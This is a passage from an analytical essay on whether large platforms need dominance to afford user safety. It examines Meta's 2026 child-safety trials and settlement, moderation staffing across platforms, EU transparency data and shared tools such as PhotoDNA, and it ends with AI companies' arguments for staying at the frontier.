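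The argument is weaker when the harm comes from heavy use of the app. Bickert replied that the algorithms were not designed to keep people scrolling endlessly, and that showing people relevant and valuable content served Meta's long-term interest. A teenager who is up at two in the morning may find every video relevant. Sending her to bed would be good for her, but Meta would lose revenue from the ads she would have seen. Meta might still gain in the long run if exhausted teenagers, or their parents, would otherwise give up on the app. However, a manager who has to report this quarter's usage can measure the loss much more easily than the gain.

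### Scam advertising

The commercial case is weaker for fraudulent advertisements, because blocking them means Meta must turn away paying customers. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated its income from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, managers had limited how much revenue the team vetting suspicious advertisers could cost the company. Meta replied that Reuters had presented a selective view. It called the estimate rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate advertisements, and said that the limit came from a revenue forecast and was not a hard rule.

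Some limit is defensible, because fraud-detection software also flags honest shops, and a small business can fail if it loses its main source of customers. But a company worried about honest shops would limit how many it banned by mistake. A limit on lost revenue equally protects the income a company earns from scammers, and it ignores what victims lose. If scammers stole twice as much from people, the limit would stay the same.

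Meta's answer matters because forecasting the cost of enforcement is ordinary budgeting, while setting a ceiling on enforcement is a decision to tolerate some fraud. The documents are stronger evidence that Meta knew roughly how much it stood to lose than that it always put the money first. No court has ruled on what the documents mean.

### What juries have found

Courts began to test similar claims about children in 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as KGM said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features, including autoplay and the endless feed. In March the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta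 appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) puts Meta's share at 70%, or $4.2 million.

Meta has appealed. It maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a serious objection to drawing any general conclusion from one person's history. The verdict is also narrower than many of the headlines suggested. Negligence means that Meta failed to take reasonable care, and a company can fail in this way without having weighed a child's health against its revenue.

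New Mexico has brought two cases against Meta. In the first, a jury found in March that Meta had misled people about young users' safety. The second, a privacy case that began with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, also covered Meta's public statements about moderation. The Indian Express' *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds* reports that jurors found 26 of 29 statements misleading, including some on hate speech and misinformation. They sided with Meta on its statements about fact-checking and its efforts to remove harmful content.

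| Case | Result | Position by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million | Meta is appealing |
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury set a $375 million penalty; judge added $567 million for teenagers' mental health and ordered changes to the apps | Meta has said it will appeal |
| Oakland, claims by the states | No verdict; Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and change its apps | Judge approved the settlement in August |
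| New Mexico, privacy and moderation | Jury found 26 statements misleading; judge set a $25 billion penalty | Meta has said it will appeal |

### The states' trial in Oakland

The largest case never reached a finding. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta on 18 August in federal court in Oakland, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young users and had misled the public about the risks. They and 25 other states also accused Meta of illegally collecting data about children under 13. The jury's verdict would have been only advisory, as Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) explains, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would have decided whether Meta was liable.

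The states' first witness was Arturo Béjar, the former head of site integrity who also gave evidence in the FTC's case. He worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to study how teenagers fared on Instagram. He testified that performance reviews and pay for people who worked on the apps depended mostly on how many users the apps had and how long those users stayed. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said (Ortutay (2026), Associated Press, in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). If he was right about pay, even employees who cared about safety would have had a reason to avoid anything that reduced use.

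Béjar blamed Zuckerberg personally for the culture. He said changes happened only when Zuckerberg ordered them, and "if Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months". Facebook hired Burmese-speaking reviewers slowly for years and then quickly, which fits that description.

Béjar gave the example of Meta's rule that users must be at least 13. Meta says it works to find and remove younger children, but he testified that his research had found tens of thousands of them on Instagram. He said that Meta had some of the best technology in the world for detecting fake accounts, but no goals or measurements for checking users it suspected of being under 13. Checking ages is hard to do well, because a child can enter a false birth date and software that estimates ages will lock out some adults. But setting a goal is easy, and the lack of one would suggest that nobody senior wanted to know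 how many users were under 13.

Meta's lawyers got some useful concessions from Arturo Béjar. He agreed that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, including some he considered well qualified. In his second period there, he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg and had lacked access to some of the company's resources. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* reports that a lawyer also asked whether he had solved any of the problems he worked on, and he said none had been solved. The question was fair, because if a capable team that wanted to protect children could not solve these problems, the fact that they persist doesn't prove that Meta was unwilling to try.

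### The break reminder

The best evidence on whether Meta would accept people using its products less comes from Take a Break, a minor feature that Instagram introduced in 2021 to prompt people to stop after scrolling for a while. Users had to switch it on themselves, and very few teenagers did. Béjar said it was "designed to fail" and compared it to an airbag that drivers have to turn on each time they get into the car.

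George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the team wanted the reminder to be turned on automatically for younger teenagers but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how often and how long people used the app (Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*).

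Meta had already built the reminder, so changing the default would have cost almost nothing in engineering. In the formula, C was close to zero, so the decision depended entirely on u. A small company with no money to spare could have made the same change in an afternoon. Volichenko's story is therefore more damaging to the argument for dominance than a story about an unfunded project, because more revenue could not have changed the decision. He left because he felt his values differed from the company's, and his managers may have had reasons he didn't hear. But his account is specific, and he gave it under oath.

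Since Meta launched separate accounts for teenagers in 2024, the reminder has been on by default for them. Béjar's criticism therefore applies to the earlier version, which he knew as a contractor. Mosseri also had some reason to object to questions about the reminder's low early use. He told the court that Instagram had launched many safety features and tried to improve them over time.

The states had sued in 2023, between the refusal that Volichenko described and the new default. This timing fits the idea that Meta acts when L rises but doesn't prove it, and Meta was also facing criticism in Congress and the press. Volichenko said he was told that his team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits. If so, legal pressure led Meta to create a team that could recommend safety measures before it made Meta willing to adopt them.

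The jury also saw an internal passage about how Meta responds to regulators, which read in part, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said several times that he did not remember whether he had written it. A single passage is poor evidence of company policy, but it describes a choice open to a profitable company when a fine is smaller than the revenue it would lose by complying. A richer company can make that choice more often because it can pay more fines.

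### The settlement

Meta settled in the second week of the trial. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has accepted or rejected the testimony that Béjar and Volichenko gave in Oakland. The judge approved the agreement within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

Users under 18 now have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. The measures listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also include hidden like counts and a requirement that Meta answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. These are the kind of measures Meta had the least commercial reason to adopt on its own,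 because an effective time limit reduces the number of advertisements it can show.

Critics found gaps in Meta's settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the agreement leaves the endless feed unchanged. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's data and staff, but its recommendations don't bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit group, expects that the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. If so, parents would still depend on Meta's own account of how safe its apps are.

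The settlement money is large by the standards of earlier cases but modest beside Meta's income. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that it was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow". AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, including a separate agreement with Texas. Meta (2026) says it is certain to pay about $12.7 billion of this, in yearly instalments over a decade, which is about $1.3 billion a year. Meta had just made $16 billion in a single quarter, so the payments would take roughly 2% of its annual profits if they stay at that level.

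Meta will owe the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks, and pay matching sums. Meta's own limits would then tighten to one hour a day on each app and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta explains this condition by saying that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another".

Meta has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals restricted, but the explanation is plausible, and it complicates the case against dominance. Once a teenager reaches the time limit, Meta loses the advertising revenue whether she goes to sleep or opens TikTok. But if she gets used to spending her evenings on TikTok, she may stop opening Instagram at all, which a monopolist would not have to worry about. So competition can encourage measures that users want, since they may leave without them, and discourage measures that users would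 rather avoid. Warren's argument that rivals would make Facebook treat people better fits the measures users want much better than the ones they would rather avoid.

Even so, the second kind doesn't require a monopoly. A law or settlement that binds every large app removes the advantage of being the one without limits and doesn't give any company more power over its users. Meta was in effect asking for this when it called on YouTube and TikTok to join.

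### Whether the threat of lawsuits is large enough

The penalties so far vary so much that it is hard to say what a company in Meta's position should now expect to pay for a safety failure. The Los Angeles award would not change any decision on its own, but lawyers had chosen that case to test thousands of others. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 pending personal injury claims against the four largest social media companies. If each claim cost Meta $4.2 million, the total would be about $41 billion. The true cost should be far lower, because many claims will fail and some may not involve Meta, but managers would still have to consider it when choosing a default setting.

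The penalty in the second New Mexico case was much larger. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, after finding that the law justified more than $219 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. That is more than Meta agreed to pay all the states combined in the August settlement, and about five months of its profit at the recent rate. Meta called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and said it was confident of winning on appeal. If the penalty survives, L will be large enough to outweigh a good deal of lost advertising. If an appeals court cuts it to a few hundred million dollars, Meta could pay it out of a few days' profit.

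Such penalties also give companies a reason to be careful about what they say. Both New Mexico juries found that Meta had misled people. A company can reduce the risk of such a verdict by making its apps safer or by promising less, which is cheaper but doesn't help children.

Meta has also been settling with individuals. In late October it reached agreements with two teenagers, known as S.J. and K.D.B., whose claims were due to be tried together in Los Angeles, leaving Snap, which owns Snapchat, as the only remaining defendant (The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026)). Florida refused to join the states' agreement because it considered the payments too small. In mid-November TikTok, YouTube and Snap had still not settled with the states suing them, so Instagram's two-hour limit for teenagers stayed in place and Meta retained its $5.3 billion.

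## Do smaller platforms protect their users less well?

If Zuckerberg is right that a company has to dominate its market before it can protect people, smaller platforms such as Twitter, Pinterest and Reddit should have protected their users visibly less well than Facebook. Some of them had fewer moderators per user, and most cover fewer languages. There is much less evidence about how much harm their users encountered, and what exists does not rank the largest platforms as the safest.

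### Twitter before and after the sale

Vice interviewed current and former Twitter employees in October 2019, a week after the public heard Zuckerberg say that Twitter could not put in the investment. Twitter then had about 1,500 people enforcing its rules and 320 million monthly users, or 4.7 people per million users. Facebook had about 15,000 for 2.38 billion users, or 6.3 per million. Zuckerberg was right that Facebook had more reviewers per user, but it had only about a third more.

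Employing its enforcement staff was a greater financial strain for Twitter than for Facebook. Twitter's 2019 revenue was about $3.5 billion, so it had roughly 430 enforcement staff per $1 billion of revenue, while Facebook had about 210. Facebook earned around $30 per user and Twitter around $11. Twitter's difficulty therefore came more from low revenue per user than from having few users. Dominance can raise revenue per user, because advertisers with few alternatives pay more, but so can better-targeted ads or an audience in richer countries.

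Money was only part of the difference. Zuckerberg thought Twitter was too small to moderate well, but Vijaya Gadde, who ran Twitter's legal, policy and safety work, told Vice that the company was too big to enforce very specific rules, which was Facebook's approach. Twitter often hid an offensive reply behind a warning or pushed it down in search results instead of deleting it. Gadde also said that stricter rules had done little to change how people behaved.

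Former Twitter employees said that in the company's early years, five or six people wrote and enforced the rules, using a basic email system. One said the company deliberately made tweets hard to report so that it would need fewer people to answer the reports, which Twitter denied. The growth team reportedly "tended to have priority over everything", because suspending people or making it harder to open an account reduced the number of monthly users. Twitter had followed the advice to grow first, but it never reached the dominant position that was supposed to let it afford safety.

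Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. The company reported its staff cuts to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which published the figures in *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. Trust and safety staff fell by a third worldwide and safety engineers by 80%. The number of moderators the company employed directly fell by more than half, though it also used contractors.

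When Musk bought Twitter, the number of users changed much less than the number of safety engineers, so the sale comes close to showing what happens when a platform's protection changes but its size does not. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey and colleagues, 2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before. The study could not establish that the staff cuts caused the increase, because Musk also let many banned users return. Whatever the cause, the increase did not happen because Twitter became smaller.

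Many advertisers left. According to Social Media Today (2026), X sold $710 million of advertising in the first half of 2026, compared with about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2022. Musk's own posts and the loss of sales staff probably account for some of that. Still, the fall contrasts with the 2020 boycott of Facebook, which hardly affected Facebook's revenue. Advertisers could do without Twitter, so it had more to lose than Facebook by neglecting safety, but this did not deter Musk, who was willing to bear the loss.

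### Platforms that started with little money

Pinterest, a site where people collect and share pictures, opened in 2010. By April 2012 its staff counted pornography and spam among its emerging problems, according to the timeline McCoy presented at the FTC trial. The company hired Impermium, the anti-spam firm that Instagram turned down that June. By October Pinterest had written its own machine-learning filter for spam sign-ups and ended the contract. It was also using PhotoDNA that year.

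Julia Roberts of Pinterest testified that the company's first real enforcement tool, Stingray, dated from 2013. In 2014 Pinterest launched its own rules engine, a program that lets staff add a rule, such as holding back any new account that posts fifty links in an hour, without rewriting the site. Pinterest replaced it with a better version in 2018.

Pinterest did not begin selling advertising until 2014, so investors must have paid for most of this work. This counts against the strong version of the argument, at least for spam and known abuse images. But McCoy was giving evidence against Meta, and his timeline shows only when Pinterest acquired its tools, not how much spam its users still saw.

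Pinterest handled a less obvious danger badly. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died from an act of self-harm in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about depression and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. Pinterest had even emailed her suggestions for more. At the inquest in 2022, one of its executives admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it. Instagram, which had several times as many users and Facebook's money, also failed to protect her.

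Reddit depends on volunteers to run its thousands of communities and set local rules on top of the company's own. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimated from moderators' activity logs that they worked at least 466 hours a day in total. At $20 an hour, that comes to $3.4 million a year, or nearly 3% of Reddit's 2019 revenue. The true value is higher, because the logs recorded actions such as removing a post but not the time moderators spent discussing difficult cases.

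Volunteers also ease the disagreement over rules that Masnick and Luu described. A community for grieving parents can forbid jokes that a comedy community encourages, and each has moderators who understand why. Volunteer moderation fails when the moderators welcome abuse. In 2015 Reddit's paid staff had to close several racist and abusive communities. Researchers at Georgia Tech, whose work Vice describes, found that many of their users left the site and that those who stayed posted less hate speech. Volunteers can also stop work, as they did in June 2023, when moderators temporarily closed thousands of communities to protest new charges for outside software, some of which they relied on.

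Bluesky, a small rival to X with hardly any revenue, grew from about 3 million accounts to about 26 million during 2024. By its own count, it received 6.5 million reports from users that year, compared with 358,000 the year before. It used investors' money to expand its moderation team from about 25 people to about 100. In November, when about 3,000 reports were arriving every hour, the company said it was dealing first with the worst material, such as child abuse images.

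Bluesky also lets outsiders run labelling services. A group can label posts as spam or transphobic, for example, and users who subscribe to its service can hide posts with those labels. This costs Bluesky little, but it protects only the people who know about the labels and choose to use them.

### What platforms report to the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on very large services. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population. Every six months, these services must publish reports on their moderation that include the languages their moderators speak. Neither Reddit nor Bluesky is on the list of reports in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency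 online*, so the reports only allow comparisons between the largest companies and other large ones.

The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a Danish government research centre, collected the table's user numbers, staff numbers and languages in *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026). The figures cover the second half of 2025, the first period for which every platform had to use the same template. The remaining columns show staff divided by users.

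| Platform | EU monthly users | Moderators | Moderators per million EU users | Official EU languages covered (of 24) | Danish speakers per million Danish users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 551 million | 7,704 | 14 | 23 | 3 |
| YouTube | 479 million | not given | – | 23 | 3 |
| TikTok | 178 million | 3,674 | 21 | 22 | 7 |
| Snapchat | 97 million | 1,430 | 15 | 13 | 21 |
| Pinterest | 85 million | 424 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
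| X | 65 million | 1,059 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 55 million | 1,460 | 26 | 12 | 0 |

Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, so the table adds their users together, which double-counts the many people who use both apps. If every Facebook user also used Instagram, Meta would have about 27 moderators per million people, slightly more than LinkedIn. YouTube counts accounts, which outnumber the EU's inhabitants.

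The number of moderators per million users does not rise steadily with platform size. LinkedIn is the smallest platform in the table and has one of the highest figures, while Pinterest has by far the lowest. Language coverage follows size much more closely, as one would expect if each new language adds a fixed cost. LinkedIn's 1,460 moderators all speak English, but at most 132 of them speak another official EU language.

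Manuel Tonneau and colleagues found the same pattern in reports from 2023 and 2024, which they analysed in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025). The Media Leader reports their finding that people whose national language had no moderator made up 14% of X's users in the EU (16 million people), 16% of LinkedIn's and 7% of Snapchat's. YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly every official language. This is the best evidence in the European figures for Zuckerberg's side.

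But a company may have very few people covering a language. Meta listed 2,961 Spanish speakers and 1,923 Portuguese speakers, many of whom presumably review posts from Latin America. It also listed three Estonian speakers, two Latvian speakers and one Maltese speaker. TikTok, with a third as many users, had four Estonian speakers and five Latvian speakers.

Companies of similar size have also made opposite choices. Snapchat increased its Danish-speaking moderators from 15 in 2023 to 56 two years later, while TikTok's fell from 27 to 11. Across the EU, TikTok had 6,354 moderators in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, although it had gained users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Social Media Today reports that software made 94.1% of TikTok's 104 million removals in those six months without human review. Meta also plans to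 employ fewer people to review posts.

### Why the counts do not measure harm

A moderator in these reports may work full-time or for a few hours a month. Some platforms count a person three times if they speak three languages. X reported 1,088 English-speaking moderators but a total of 1,059 moderators, which cannot be right.

Counts of moderation decisions are no better as a measure of how well platforms protect users. In an average month Pinterest made about 355,000 decisions per million users on its own initiative, TikTok 293,000 and YouTube 10,000. Pinterest could have 35 times as much bad content per user as YouTube, search for it more thoroughly, or count every saved copy of a picture separately. The counts also cover different actions, since YouTube mostly deletes content while more than half of TikTok's decisions only make a post harder to find. Nobody can convert the counts into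 a share of all posts, because the companies do not have to report how much people post.

A high count of decisions can include many mistakes. TikTok received 2.5 million complaints a month about its decisions and reversed 46% of the decisions challenged. Counts can also change because a company moderates less or records its figures differently. Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish campaign group, found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. At Snapchat, the recorded number of user reports about child sexual exploitation fell from 50,000 a month to about 100 because the company changed how it filled in the form.

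Even the figures that look worst for Meta may reflect differences in how platforms count actions. The DSA lets regulators appoint trusted flaggers, organisations with expertise in spotting illegal content. Facebook took 3 actions for every 100 items these flaggers reported, compared with 53 at X and 62 at TikTok. Each month, Facebook received 366 of their reports, covering 5,255 items, and took 182 actions. If it counted one action for each report it accepted, however many items the report listed, it acted on about half of the reports. For ordinary users' reports, Facebook's rate was much lower than X's by either method, at 9 actions per 100 items or 20 per 100 reports, compared with 64 and 97 at X.

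INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, found similar gaps in earlier reports. X did not connect the number of hate-speech complaints with the number of posts it removed, and Meta put hate speech in a broader category of illegal content.

The number of moderators may be a poor guide to how well a platform protects its users. Snapchat had the most Danish-speaking moderators per user in the table, yet the European Commission's *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules* (2026) announced a formal inquiry into whether the app exposes children to grooming, recruitment by criminals and drug sales. The inquiry does not establish that it does. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the Commission went further with TikTok in July and reached a preliminary finding. The Commission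 objected that children can make their accounts public, and that the app can recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. Hiring moderators would not fix either problem, and changing the settings would cost very little.

### Tests by outsiders

Reporting the same kind of material to several platforms and recording what each one does gives a fairer comparison. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati describes two such tests. Experts in a European project reported 1,130 cases of illegal hate speech to Facebook, X and TikTok between January 2023 and June 2024. The platforms removed 247, or 22%, and Facebook removed the smallest share.

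Red Barnet, the Danish branch of Save the Children, is a trusted flagger. In 2025 it reported 28 cases of illegal content to Instagram, which removed the content in 46% of them. Snapchat removed the content in 70% of the cases reported to it, and TikTok in 100%. Instagram took ten days on average to answer, and 74 days in one case. The numbers are small and the cases may have differed between platforms, but Meta came last in both tests despite having the most money.

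Those tests measure how a platform responds to a report, but most users who see something harmful never make one. Surveys can come closer to measuring exposure. The University of Southern California's Neely Center asks American adults about each platform they use, including whether they have recently had a bad experience there or seen content they considered bad for the world. In its early results, Twitter and Facebook were both among the worst. Facebook was many times larger and richer than Twitter, so neither size nor money explained which platforms did badly.

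Surveys are also flawed, because people who spend three hours a day on an app will see more bad things than people who open it once a week, and users who are easily upset will report more. Meta, YouTube and Snapchat each publish estimates of how often users see content that breaks the company's rules, but the rules differ, so the figures can't be compared. A good comparison would have independent reviewers judge what random samples of users saw on each platform, by a single standard. Until somebody does that regularly, nobody can say whether smaller platforms in general are more dangerous or safer.

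### How PhotoDNA recognises a picture

Even if small companies can't afford to build everything themselves, they may be able to borrow or rent it. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, is the most successful example. Pinterest had it in 2012, and by 2016 Twitter was using it alongside its own rules engine and machine learning. It works as follows:

1. Trained staff at an organisation such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children confirm that a picture shows child sexual abuse.
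2. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to a standard size, so that changes in colour or resolution matter less.
3. It divides the picture into a grid and measures how sharply the brightness changes within each square.
4. It records these measurements as a list of 144 numbers, the picture's hash. The organisation shares the hash with platforms, which never need to hold the picture itself.
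5. When somebody uploads a photograph, the platform calculates its hash in the same way and compares it with every hash on the list.

The comparison looks for hashes that are close, since people often crop or compress a picture before sharing it again. One way to measure the distance between two hashes, a and b, is to add up the squared differences between their numbers:

D = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²

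The software reports a match if D is below a chosen limit. Suppose hashes had only four numbers and a known picture had the hash 10, 40, 25, 5. A compressed copy might have the hash 11, 39, 25, 6, which gives a distance of 3. An unrelated photograph with the hash 40, 5, 10, 30 would be 2,975 away. A limit of 50 would match the copy but not the photograph. A higher limit catches more of the heavily edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures, which is why many platforms ask a person to check a match before acting on it.

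Microsoft provides PhotoDNA free to qualifying organisations, and others maintain the lists of known child sexual abuse images. A small platform has to pay only for connecting the system and dealing with the matches. Being large doesn't make a platform better at recognising known images. Nor does having the tool guarantee that a company will connect it quickly, since Instagram was slow to do so under Facebook's ownership.

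### Spreading the cost without merging

Separate companies can get much of the benefit that Zuckerberg said Facebook's apps got from common ownership by sharing the fixed costs of safety. If ten platforms of equal size split these costs, each would pay about as little per user as a single platform ten times the size, although connecting ten different systems would use up some of the savings.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube began a shared database of hashes for terrorist images and videos in 2016. After a gunman streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, people uploaded edited copies faster than any one company could find them. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies in a day and added hashes for more than 800 versions to the database. Smaller companies using the database could then block versions they had never seen, so they benefited from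 having a company as large as Facebook in the market without being owned by it.

Newer projects share the software that staff use. ROOST, a non-profit that started in 2025 with more than $27 million from backers including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, publishes free safety tools, including a rules engine that came from Discord, a chat service. A start-up can now download roughly the kind of program that Pinterest had to write in 2014, though it still needs engineers to run it and people who know which rules to write.

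Companies can also hire outside firms to review posts. Twitter told Vice that it used Cognizant, a contractor that also reviewed posts for Facebook. Such a firm can keep a night shift or a few Finnish speakers busy by combining work from several clients, even if no single client has enough for them. Companies could share an appeals service in the same way. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA, accepts cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparenzbericht* (2026).

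### What small platforms cannot easily borrow

Hash lists cover only pictures that somebody has already found, so they miss new photographs of abuse and images newly made with an image generator. They also can't detect grooming, which consists of conversations that may look harmless one message at a time. To detect grooming, a company needs to understand how people use its own service, and a general-purpose tool doesn't include that knowledge.

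Covering rare languages remains expensive even when companies share suppliers. Ten platforms that hire the same supplier still have no Estonian speaker if the supplier doesn't employ one. They could split the cost of one, but somebody would have to organise it, and each company would rather let the others pay. Meta has only three Estonian speakers, which suggests that dominance does not solve this problem either.

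Smaller platforms are also vulnerable when they depend on suppliers. Smyte sold tools against spam, fraud and harassment to dozens of companies until Twitter bought it in June 2018. Twitter shut off the service almost at once, and some customers had to take down or rebuild part of their defences that day. Free software reduces this risk because nobody can withdraw a copy that a platform has already downloaded. But hash lists need constant updating, so a platform that uses one still depends on whoever maintains it.

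In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2020) warned that platforms working together can come to act as a cartel over what people may say. If one company wrongly labels a video as terrorist propaganda and adds it to a shared database, the video may disappear from many sites, and the person who made it may never learn who decided. Smaller companies are the least able to check each entry, so they are likely to adopt the judgement of the largest companies, which could then set the rules for their competitors.

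Douek's objection is weak for images of child sexual abuse, which she treats as a special case, because they are illegal almost everywhere and seldom open to interpretation. It is much stronger for terrorist content, because the same footage of a bombing can be propaganda when one account posts it and evidence of a war crime when another does. Letting an outside auditor examine the database and allowing people to appeal against entries would address much of her criticism. Both would cost money, but small platforms would pay the least if large ones contributed in proportion to their revenue.

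### Do strict rules favour the largest companies?

Critics of regulation often say that strict safety laws protect large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more users. The argument is sound where the cost of complying is fixed, and there is some evidence for it from privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated because sites tended to keep the large suppliers. Moderation law may work differently, but a similar effect is plausible.

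Zuckerberg has supported rules of this kind. In 2021 he proposed that Congress protect platforms from lawsuits over users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding illegal content, though he suggested that the standard could depend on a platform's size. Critics replied that Facebook already had such systems and its challengers did not.

The DSA already varies platforms' duties by size. Very large platforms must assess the risks they create, undergo an independent audit every year, and give researchers access to data. Smaller platforms have lighter duties, and firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from most of the duties specific to platforms, including publishing their user numbers. Germany's earlier law on hateful posts, which reduced hate on the platforms it covered, applied only to social networks with more than 2 million registered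 users in the country. With thresholds like these, a government can require Meta to spend more on safety without requiring the same of a start-up.

A size threshold gives a company just below 45 million users a reason to stay there, or to count its users in a way that keeps the total under the limit. A law based only on size would also exempt small sites, which can be unusually dangerous. The Christchurch gunman announced his attack on 8chan, a message board with a tiny fraction of Facebook's audience, where many users cheered him on.

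The UK's Online Safety Act covers services of every size, although it requires more of large or risky ones. In December 2024 the person who ran LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced that it would close because the legal risk was too great for one individual. Other people later took it over. Ofcom has said that it expects only modest measures from small, low-risk services, but a volunteer who faces a possible fine of £18 million may not want to rely on that. A regulator could reduce that fear by publishing a short list of steps, including the use of free tools, that would count as compliance for a small forum.

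## Why do AI companies say they must stay at the frontier?

When Zuckerberg argued that size pays for safety, he was defending a company that was already huge. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, had something harder to explain: why people who think AI could cause a catastrophe should build the most capable models themselves. Their leaders have given four reasons, which often run together:

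1. The funding claim: revenue pays for safety research.
2. The access claim: safety research needs the most capable models.
3. The influence claim: a leading company can shape its rivals' conduct and the law.
4. The lead claim: a company that is ahead can afford to slow down and be careful.

Only the funding claim is the platforms' argument in its original form.

### Paying for the models

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in computers and staff. The non-profit kept control, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has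 ever raised" (Fortune, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, 2019). OpenAI's later *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* says the company estimated in 2019 that it would need about $10 billion, more than it could get from donations.

Zuckerberg was taking credit for Facebook's spending on people to protect users, whereas OpenAI needed money mainly to build AI. Safety was one of three areas in which its 100 or so employees worked. OpenAI didn't expect sales to pay for this work soon, since it planned to develop technology rather than products. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

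Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, linked money to the frontier more directly in a July 2025 internal message that WIRED obtained. He told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest. "Without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier," he wrote. In the quoted passages, he was explaining how to stay at the frontier rather than how to pay for safety.

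Safety research alone costs far less than frontier models. A team of 200 people who each cost $1 million a year would need $200 million a year, which a government or a few rich donors could pay. The claim that companies need large revenues to fund safety research is therefore mostly about paying for the models, and it depends on whether safety researchers need them.

### Which research needs a frontier model?

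Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest statement of the access claim. The company, which former OpenAI staff had founded two years earlier, called the need to do safety research on frontier systems "a major reason Anthropic exists as an organization". It expected that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a difficult question, and researchers can't tell whether the method works if the models argue badly. Researchers also need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. Anthropic also thought that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models could prove it.

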